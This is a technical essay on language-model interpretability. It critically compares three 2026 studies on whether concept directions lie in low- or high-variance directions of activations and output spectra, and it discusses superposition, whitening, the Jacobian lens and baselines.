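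This answer changes the hypothesis. In the 2022 picture, overlap is mainly an unwanted effect of limited space, and features should be as close to orthogonal as possible. If correlated features share directions because this improves their readings, it matters which features overlap, and related features need not be nearly orthogonal. Engels and colleagues instead change the hypothesis by allowing each feature to occupy several dimensions, so that a circle counts as one feature, while keeping the sum of many sparse, nearly orthogonal features. Both versions keep the claim that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, and the objection doesn't affect that claim.

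It is still unclear how much language models rely on helpful interference. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, call it an open question whether networks filter interference or use it. The "Beatles" experiment suggests testing this by removing related features from a language model's activation and measuring how accurately the model still reads a given feature. Accuracy should fall if the model relies on the related features, and stay the same or improve if it mainly filters interference.

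## Concept directions and high-variance directions

If models stored concepts mainly along low-variance directions, we could infer little about the number of concepts from a spectrum with a few dominant directions. Low effective dimension would then be easy to reconcile with superposition. Three studies from 2026 are relevant to this proposal, and their results seem to conflict.

### An inner product based on the output matrix

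Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, set out to test a different idea. In 2024, Park, Choe and Veitch had argued that the ordinary dot product is the wrong way to compare concept directions. They proposed the *causal inner product*

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v,

where Σ is the covariance of the model's output vectors, one for each token. Directions in which the output vectors differ greatly count for less. Under this inner product, concepts that can change independently of each other, such as a word's gender and its language, should be orthogonal. Using it amounts to whitening every vector with Σ and then taking ordinary dot products.

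If this is the natural geometry, using it should help carry a concept vector from one language to another. The usual method finds the rotation that best maps one language's vectors onto the other's. Acharya and colleagues whitened the vectors first, rotated them and then reversed the whitening, using 17 models and four pairs of European languages. This beat the plain rotation in 50.3% of the 68 combinations. A control that replaced Σ with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors beat the plain rotation in 51.0%.

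The specific directions in Σ therefore gave no advantage. Acharya and colleagues attribute any benefit of whitening to its damping of strong directions, but success rates were near one half, so whitening hardly helped. The test also doesn't show whether the inner product makes independent concepts orthogonal, which was the original claim.

### Concepts in the spectrum of the output vectors

Having computed the eigenvectors of Σ for every model, Acharya and colleagues examined where concepts lie among them. They used 27 concepts, including verb forms, grammatical contrasts and word meanings, each defined by 4 to 228 pairs of words. A concept's direction v was the average difference between the final-layer activations of the paired words. The share of its squared length along eigenvector uᵢ is

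Eᵢ = (v·uᵢ)² / |v|².

They plotted the running total of these shares against the running total of Σ's eigenvalues, in order from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. Their score is the signed area between this curve and the diagonal. It is 0 if the shares are proportional to the eigenvalues, and close to −0.5 if the concept lies entirely in the directions with the smallest eigenvalues.

The average score was −0.282, and it was negative in all 17 models. In a separate run that followed the concepts through the layers, the score was −0.009 at the embedding layer, −0.171 after the first block, −0.295 halfway through and −0.277 at the last layer. Acharya and colleagues conclude that the network rotates concepts into low-variance directions as it processes context.

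Most of this score is expected by chance. A random vector's squared length is spread evenly over all eigenvectors, but the variance is concentrated in some of them. In the two Llama 3.2 models, the 10% of eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues hold 30 to 32% of the variance but only about 10% of a random vector's squared length. Random directions therefore scored between −0.16 and −0.28. The concepts scored only 0.082 lower than random directions on average, and in four of the 17 models they scored no lower.

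The change across layers also looks different if random directions score about −0.20. Concepts at the embedding layer then lie in stronger directions than random ones. After the first block they are still near chance, and they end up only somewhat below it.

Concept directions from sparse autoencoders and from trained classifiers also had negative scores, between −0.17 and −0.28. All of these scores lie within the range for random directions, though Acharya and colleagues treat them as independent confirmation. In Qwen2.5-3B, the classifiers' directions averaged −0.185 and random directions averaged −0.175.

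When Acharya and colleagues subtracted the paired words' output vectors instead of their activations, the score changed sign, averaging +0.09 across 11 models. Part of this difference is expected, because Σ describes how output vectors vary, so differences between them tend to lie along its high-variance directions. But concept pairs also scored 0.13 to 0.23 higher than random pairs of tokens in all four models they checked.

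There is a simple reason to expect opposite signs. Suppose a model has to raise the score of "queen" relative to "king", and let g be the difference between their output vectors. Moving the activation by v changes this score difference by v·g. It also changes the scores of other tokens, and the variance of these changes is vᵀΣv, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. Among all movements that change the score difference by the same amount, the one along Σ⁻¹g minimises this variance. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ amplifies the low-variance directions, so an efficient activation direction should lie more in those directions than g does. This argument ignores the final normalisation, but it doesn't require any part of the activation space to be reserved for concepts.

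Acharya and colleagues suggest instead that the strong directions encode grammar and the weak ones encode meaning. They trained classifiers to recognise parts of speech from the strongest or the weakest 10% of directions. The strong directions gave better results in six of eight models, but by only 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points, and the weak directions did better in both Qwen2.5 models. The weak directions also did better in the two models tested on Chinese. The weakest 10% did nearly as well overall even though they hold only 1.5 to 2.6% of the variance of the output vectors.

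In another experiment, they added the strong or the weak part of a concept vector to the middle layers and measured the damage to predictions. After seeing the results, they excluded 17 of 30 settings because at least one part raised perplexity by more than 1,000%. Seven of the remaining 13 showed a significant difference, and in all seven the strong part did more damage. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the strong part raised perplexity by 383% and the weak part by 223%. Some difference is unsurprising, since Σ measures how much moving an activation changes the tokens' scores. The experiment didn't establish whether the weak part alone conveys the concept.

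The paper also argues that meaning must be represented in superposition because grammar leaves far fewer dimensions for it. But even if grammar took up all of the strongest 10% of directions, the other 90% would remain for meaning.

More importantly, Σ is not the covariance of the activations. A concept in the tail of this spectrum barely changes most tokens' scores, but activations might still vary a lot along it. The study therefore doesn't directly test whether concepts lie outside the directions in which activations vary most.

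### Representations that a model can put into words

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured shares of the activations' own variance. They looked for what Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, is ready to put into words, whether or not it is about to do so. Their method is called the *Jacobian lens*. For each layer, they calculated how a small change to the activation h at token t would change the final activations at t and at every later token t′. They averaged the result over positions and 1,000 texts:

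J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t.

The lens vector of a token w is Jᵀγ(w), where γ(w) is the token's output vector. Moving an activation along the lens vector makes the model more likely, on average, to produce w now or later. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

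There are more tokens than dimensions, so the lens vectors can together span the whole space, and their span can't be used to measure their share of the variance. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore approximated each activation by a sum of a few lens vectors with positive weights. In the middle layers, this typically took about 25 lens vectors, after which adding more helped no more than adding random directions. The share of the variance these vectors explained exceeded that of a random set of the same size by at most 10 percentage points.

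Lens vectors that together account for a small share of the variance don't necessarily lie in low-variance directions. Ten percent spread over 25 directions averages 0.4% each, while an equal share in a model with 4,096 coordinates would be 0.024%. This comparison makes the lens vectors' share look larger because the method picks the best-fitting ones for each activation, but it gives no evidence that they lie in low-variance directions.

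Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that a small part of a concept's vector has a large effect on a model's answers. They computed each concept's vector by taking the activation just before the model answers "Tell me about" that concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. The best 16 lens vectors accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance. The researchers then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it, and swapped the chosen item's vector for another's. Swapping only the lens part put the new item in the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. A swap of equal size in the remainder did so in 5% of trials, and in none when they held the relevant lens readings at their original values.

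The lens is built from effects on output, so its success at changing the model's answers is partly expected. A second experiment tested unspoken steps in reasoning, using 90 two-step questions like the one about spiders. It represented each middle step with a vector, the average of activations over other prompts that implied the same step. The lens part made up roughly 10 to 15% of this vector's variance. Swapping the lens part produced the answer that fits the new middle step in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of cases, and in 6% when the lens readings were held fixed.

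The rest of the activation also affects the model's output, and which part of the variance matters depends on the task. When Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one while the model processed a Spanish passage, the model named an author who wrote in French when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. They also removed the ten strongest lens vectors at each token, except those for words the model was about to predict. Over the widest range of layers tested, this reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but hardly affected performance on multiple-choice tests or on judging whether a text is positive or negative.

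The 10% limit also depends on the vocabulary of the lens, which has vectors only for concepts that are single tokens. It has no vector for "photosynthesis", for example, so some of the remaining variance may correspond to concepts that are just as easy to put into words. In Claude Haiku 4.5, a version of the lens extended to short phrases explained 31% of the variance, but that figure is for whitened activations, so it isn't directly comparable to the 10%.

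### Concept vectors from stories

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) found evidence against the proposal in *From Stories to Features*. They used two language models to write 1,000 stories for each side of 1,036 contrasts, such as compassion and cruelty. Each pair of stories had the same setting, language and genre. For each contrast, they computed the concept vector as the difference between the two sides' average activations, excluding the first 50 tokens of every story.

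In Qwen3-8B, the activations in 32 other stories varied more from token to token along the 64 concept vectors tested than along random directions.

They also shifted the input of an MLP a short way along each direction and measured its response along the same direction. A negative response means that the MLP counteracts the shift. At block 10, the typical response was −0.34 times the shift for random directions, −0.19 for concept vectors and about −0.08 for the strongest principal components. Across most blocks from 6 to 30, the rank correlation between variance and response was 0.79 to 0.88. In the middle blocks, the response to a concept vector differed by at most 0.004 from the response to a principal component of similar variance. These MLPs therefore weakened shifts along concept vectors less than shifts along random directions, but about as much as shifts along other directions of similar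 variance.

Random directions are a weak baseline for a concept vector computed as the difference between two average activations. Such a difference tends to lie along the directions in which activations vary most, even if the two groups differ only by chance. A fairer baseline would use differences between groups of stories with shuffled labels, scaled to the same length as the concept vectors. The concept vectors are reliable with 1,000 stories per side, since vectors computed from separate halves of the stories had a cosine above 0.99.

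The choice of concepts probably matters too. At layer 25 of Qwen3-8B, the 1,036 concept vectors had a participation ratio of 10.3, and four directions held half of their total squared length. The strongest direction separates pleasant from unpleasant traits. Moods and traits that run through an entire story should produce more variance than the difference between two paired words. Reaching 90% of the squared length took 46 directions, and the chosen concepts covered only themes related to AI safety, so the low participation ratio does not mean the model is limited to ten concepts.

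### Why the results differ

The three studies measured different vectors against different standards:

| | Acharya and colleagues | Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues | Scherbakov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the vectors | Paired words | Average effect on later tokens | Matched stories |
| Main layers | Last | About 38 to 92% of the depth | Blocks 6 to 30 of 36 |
| Variance measured | Output vectors | Activations | Activations in stories |
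| Baseline | Random directions | Random set of equal size | Random directions |
| Result | Slightly weaker directions in 13 of 17 models | At most 10% of the variance | More variance than random |

Differences between models can't explain the conflict between the first and last columns, because both studies included Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B was one of the clearer cases in Acharya and colleagues' study, scoring −0.359 for concepts and −0.207 for random directions. Depth is also an unlikely explanation, since the average score in that study was just as low halfway through the network as at the end.

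The choice of spectrum could explain the conflict between the results for word-pair vectors and story vectors. For example, a concept might lie along a rogue dimension that varies greatly across activations but has the same output weight for every token. That concept's direction would have high variance in the activations and none in the centred output vectors. Projecting both sets of concept vectors onto the principal directions of both spectra, at the same layer, would show how much of the conflict comes from the choice of spectrum and how much from the vectors.

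The results of Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues are compatible with those of Scherbakov and colleagues. In 4,096 dimensions, a direction with ten times the average variance holds only 0.24% of the total variance. Concept directions can therefore have more variance than random directions and still account for little of an activation.

If the output vector of the predicted token lies 84 to 87 degrees from a main principal component, it is slightly aligned with that component, even though the angle is close to 90 degrees. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions lies about 89 degrees from any given axis, so the vector has 11 to 45 times as much of its squared length along the component as chance would give. The number of axes also matters, because a random direction lies only about 87 degrees from the subspace that ten axes span.

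### What variance says about use

The effect of a direction on the model's predictions depends on how much activations vary along it and on how strongly later layers respond. Let λᵢ be the variance along principal component i, and let gᵢ be the change in some output, such as a token's score, per unit of movement along it. If the response is linear, the variance of the output is

Σ λᵢgᵢ².

A component with a hundredth of another's variance contributes equally to the model's output if the model is ten times as sensitive to it. The spectrum gives only the variances λᵢ, not these sensitivities. Because sensitivity differs between components, zeroing a coordinate that dominates cosine similarity can leave predictions almost unchanged, and Wang and colleagues needed nearly all components of the residual stream to recover 99% of the loss.

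A direction can't carry information that distinguishes one text from another if activations vary along it by less than the rounding error. Above that level, a low-variance direction can matter if the model amplifies it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that MLPs in the middle layers responded up to about ten times as strongly to lens vectors as to random directions of the same length.

An intervention can measure sensitivity or contribution, depending on its size. The naming experiment changed the lens part and the remainder by equal amounts, although the lens part is naturally only about a quarter as long. The gap between 59% and 5% therefore measures how much more sensitive the model is to the lens part. Measuring what each part contributes in ordinary use would require swapping both at their natural sizes.
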